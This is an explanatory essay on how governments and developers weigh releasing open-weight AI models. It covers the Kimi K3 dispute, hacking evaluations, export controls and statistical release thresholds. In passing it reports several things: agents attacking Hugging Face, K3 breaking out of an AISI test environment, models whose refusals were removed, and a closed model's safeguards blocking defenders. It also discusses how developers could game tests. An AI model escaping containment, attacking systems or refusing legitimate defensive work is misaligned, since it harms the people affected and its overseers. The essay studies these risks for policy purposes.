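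The talk of sanctions rested on the White House's claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government could sanction Chinese companies over such theft, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Semafor noted that some AI experts doubted the claim about Fable. A benchmark can't settle this dispute, because two models can get similar scores for many reasons. Records of who sent large numbers of requests to Fable would be much better evidence. Whether Moonshot copied Fable also doesn't determine how dangerous K3 is, since a model trained entirely on Moonshot's own data could be just as useful to an attacker.

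The first official evidence about danger came on 23 July, when UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found K3 well behind the leading closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2. Opponents of a ban could cite K3's gap with the closed models, while supporters could cite its lead over GLM-5.2. The institutes called the results preliminary and published nothing on biological weapons, which soon became central to the argument.

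### The industry letter and Hugging Face

Thirty-two companies and organisations urged American policymakers on 24 July not to prohibit open weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their argument that open weights let an organisation keep control of its data, use a cheaper model for easier work and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories admitted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI. They added that closed models can also fail, and that a failure does more damage if everyone relies on the same few.

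The number of signatories later passed 70. Many have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells processors to people who run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. Microsoft lists Amazon among the signatories, and Amazon has since published its own open-weight model, Ergo. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that an earlier letter, from more than 200 startups, opposed a ban because it could weaken young American companies and leave a few AI giants with a monopoly. Tests of hacking ability cannot prove or disprove these economic arguments, but evidence can count for or against the claim about defenders.

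Hugging Face supplied some of that evidence the same week, when it described its response to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that Fable 5's safeguards had hindered his team, so it switched to GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly". GLM-5.2 had scored far below Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, but it was more useful in this emergency because it answered the team's requests.

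One case can't show that open weights help defenders more often than attackers. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite a report from the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That report doesn't settle the question either, since the hackers might have done the same with other tools. Developers of closed models could also help defenders by approving them for access in advance, as Anthropic does for its Mythos Preview model, but a company that has never applied may not get approval during an attack.

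### Anthropic's reply

On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He accepted much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

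Amodei's main example was biology. According to a summary by baeke.info (2026), he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to build. He wants developers to settle such questions by rigorous testing before release. The testing would have to cover the whole world, including China, and he thinks China might agree because it also wants to prevent biological weapons.

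The argument is more persuasive for biology than for hacking, because a vaccine can't be distributed in days the way a software repair can. But a test before release measures only what the model can do, and whether access helps attackers or defenders more also depends on how fast hospitals, companies and governments adapt.

Anthropic sells closed models, so strict rules for open ones could benefit it. However, its CEO, Dario Amodei, rejected one such rule, an American ban on using Chinese models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes his view that the ban would achieve little "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

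The programmer antirez replied that the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a closed laboratory while it tests a new model, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, testing the most capable models shortly before release is too late, because their developers use them long before the public does.

### Restrict Chinese models, or prepare for them?

People who want to restrict Chinese models have reasons that hold even if K3 is not the best hacker. If Moonshot did copy Fable unlawfully, sanctions would make copying less profitable for the next company. Another reason is that customers may come to depend on Chinese developers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free weights to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, in which China gives away one part, sells the products around it and benefits from the customers' reliance. Chinese models processed about 61 percent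 of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it still depends on the developer for the next version. Benchmarks show how much performance the company would lose by switching to an American or European model.

Others think a ban would be futile. A week-old Semafor column said that K3 looked "meh" in real use and that today's Chinese models couldn't do much damage, but later ones might. It recommended preparing for powerful models without safeguards, since nobody could enforce a ban on files that people copy freely. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly expects sophisticated actors to get advanced capabilities despite restrictions. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, which gives defenders "a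 short window to prepare", according to a passage quoted by Import AI (2026).

A ban could still have some effect on the largest models. Most people would have to rent hardware to run K3, and a government can stop companies in its own country from renting it out for that purpose. The government has far less control over a 27-billion-parameter model on somebody's laptop. Preparation is worthwhile in either case, but it does not justify publishing a model early if preparing would take longer than the delay.

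### The debate in China

The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China (2026). Within days, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending model weights abroad. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Beijing as trying to balance competitive models, security and control.

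ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that open release won Chinese companies trust, users around the world and brand recognition while they were catching up with American laboratories, though it cost them revenue. As these companies approach the frontier, they give away more valuable technology, and China's Ministry of Commerce fears that criminals or hostile groups could use some of it to attack critical infrastructure.

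Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before releasing it. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models for now but is making clear that it could.

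### The models that Anthropic switched off

A government can restrict access to a closed model because the developer still controls it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order was a private letter. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and was apparently triggered by a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

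A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. If the Commerce Department had been wrong to worry, it could correct the mistake within weeks, with real but limited harm to Anthropic and its customers.

An equivalent order about K3 after 27 July might have stopped some companies from offering the model, but it couldn't have disabled the copies. A government can therefore reasonably suspend a closed model on fairly limited evidence while it investigates, whereas the decision to publish weights needs stronger evidence beforehand. The power to switch a model off also has a downside for users. At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron warned about the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A French hospital running its own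 copy of an open-weight model wouldn't have lost access.

### What each measure can reach

Most measures are much stronger before publication than after it.

| Measure | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Can lead the developer to delay, retrain or cancel the release | Can warn defenders, but can't recall the model |
| Staged release | Lets the developer watch for misuse and withdraw access | No longer limits who can use the model |
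| Duties on hosts | Cover customers of the developer's service | Cover rented models and large download sites, but not private copies |
| Export controls | Can require a licence to transfer the weights | Can restrict companies and hardware, but not existing copies |
| EU duties on developers | Require evaluation of the riskiest models | Require incident reports; can also apply to companies that change a model substantially |

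Tse and colleagues list options between a paid service and full publication, such as letting only approved researchers download the weights. This restriction gives outsiders time to look for problems, but a single leaked copy can end it.

Hosts can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. These checks would catch more misuse of a very large model, which few people can run at home, than of a small one. Download sites have a harder job. Tse and colleagues note that the original restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals somebody has removed.

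In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on certain closed weights (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*), but the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. In July 2026, US lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models, while the administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A kill switch would be hard to enforce on open weights because users could try to remove it from their copies.

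In October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described American sanctions as a possibility. Licensing weights would also raise a constitutional question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it's unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

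### Chinese and European rules

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include performance, usage, safety and training efficiency.

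ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the size limit, including K3, and none above the computing limit. The draft would also ban the export of some AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the public comment period ran until 15 November and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal five days later. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration covers permission to use model weights abroad, although Akin says the exact scope remains unsettled.

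The proposal leaves considerable room for open releases. The commerce ministry says that technology already in the public domain falls outside the controls and that exports for open-source development will get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is above the size limit, on 4 November despite the draft.

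The European Union's AI Act gives developers duties but doesn't require them to get permission for each release. As adopted in 2024, it exempts open-source models from some documentation unless they pose a systemic risk, which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Tse and colleagues say that developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect their systems, even if the licence is open. A company that modifies a model can become subject to a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities or risks.

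Epoch AI estimates that by October the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit and far below the Chinese one. The two limits have different consequences, so neither is simply too high or too low, but the gap between them shows that a government can't tell from training compute alone when a model becomes dangerous.

### Who runs the test, and what result triggers action?

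A developer knows its model best but wants to release it. A government institute doesn't profit from the release but may have other interests. CAISI, for example, belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and issued the order to Anthropic. Working with AISI on the K3 assessment added a second government's judgement, and using the public ExploitBench let others repeat that part once they had the weights.

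An independent tester is of limited use without access to the model, and Moonshot's hosting restricted access to K3. AISI planned to run its usual tests after the weights came out, when the results could still inform defenders but could no longer affect the decision to publish. A proper test before release requires the developer to hand over the weights, so the tester has to protect them from theft and contain the agent. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

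The institutes also set no score at which K3 would have been too dangerous to release. If governments and developers agree on a threshold before the test, neither can choose one to fit the result. Size and training compute are easy to check but poor guides to danger, since a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. A developer could also avoid a 2-trillion-parameter limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion.

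Another problem with rankings is that a model can leave China's top ten because its rivals have improved, even though its own abilities haven't changed. It can also enter the top ten for safety, which is unlikely to make it more dangerous. Tse and colleagues suggest a different relative rule, with the strictest tests for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks for those far behind. This saves effort on weak models, but if closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could become very dangerous while remaining far behind them.

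China's draft also uses agents' success rates and the depth of the tasks they can carry out as criteria for control, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. These criteria are more relevant than a parameter count. But changing the scaffold, time limit or host can move a success rate by many points, so a legal threshold has to specify the test setup as well as the percentage.

### When the margin of error crosses the threshold

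Suppose a government and a developer agree that an agent's weights must stay private if the agent completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least 20 percent of attempts. Before the test, the developer retrains the agent to be as good at hacking as possible. The agent then succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 30 percent, so the true rate could be above or below the threshold.

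A permissive rule blocks the release only if the whole interval is above 20 percent, while a cautious rule allows it only if the whole interval is below 20 percent. The table shows the outcome under each rule, using exact binomial calculations.

| | Permissive rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision after 6 successes in 40 | Publish | Hold back |
| Successes in 40 that allow release | 13 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
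| Chance of release if the true rate is 30% | 70% | Under 0.1% |
| Chance of release if the true rate is 10% | Over 99.9% | 22% |
| Decision after only two attempts | Always publish | Always hold back |

The permissive rule would usually allow the release of an agent whose success rate was well above the limit, while the cautious rule would usually block one whose rate was only half the limit. The last row matters because developers control how much they test. Under the permissive rule, a developer could guarantee permission by running only two attempts, since even two successes wouldn't prove that the rate exceeds 20 percent. Under the cautious rule, the developer would need at least 17 attempts with no successes. A government that adopts the permissive rule therefore has to require a minimum number of attempts.

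More testing can resolve the disagreement. If the agent succeeded in 60 of 400 attempts, still 15 percent, the interval would be about 12 to 19 percent, and both rules would allow release. But with AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the extra 360 attempts could use up to 36 billion tokens. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where estimates are not yet precise enough. The tester must choose the stopping rule in advance and account for repeated checks. Otherwise, a developer could keep checking and stop as soon as a lucky run of failures brought the interval below the threshold.

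The interval covers only luck in these attempts, not the possibility that somebody will find a better scaffold or a better way to retrain the agent. If later improvements raised the agent's success rate by half, from 15 to 22.5 percent, it would exceed the limit. Tse and colleagues therefore want risk estimates for open weights to carry wider uncertainty than those for closed models. One way to apply this is to lower the threshold, say to 12 percent, to leave room for improvements after release.

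The choice between the rules depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A month's delay temporarily deprives users and defenders of a useful model, while a mistaken release is permanent. This difference favours the cautious rule where the possible harm is severe, such as a pandemic. The permissive rule may be reasonable for a model that adds little to what attackers can already download, because holding it back would protect almost nobody.

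### When to test again

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after significant changes. This is easier to arrange for a closed model, because the developer makes most of the changes and knows when they happen. After an open release, anyone can change the model, so testers also need to watch for new scaffolds and retrained versions that other people publish. If a retest gives a worse result, the developer can't reverse the release, but hosts can restrict the model and organisations can repair their systems sooner.

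An assessment also needs an expiry date, even if the weights stay the same, because attackers' methods and society's defences both change. ExploitBench scores jumped between K3 and K3.1 Pro, so each new version of a model needs its own test before release.
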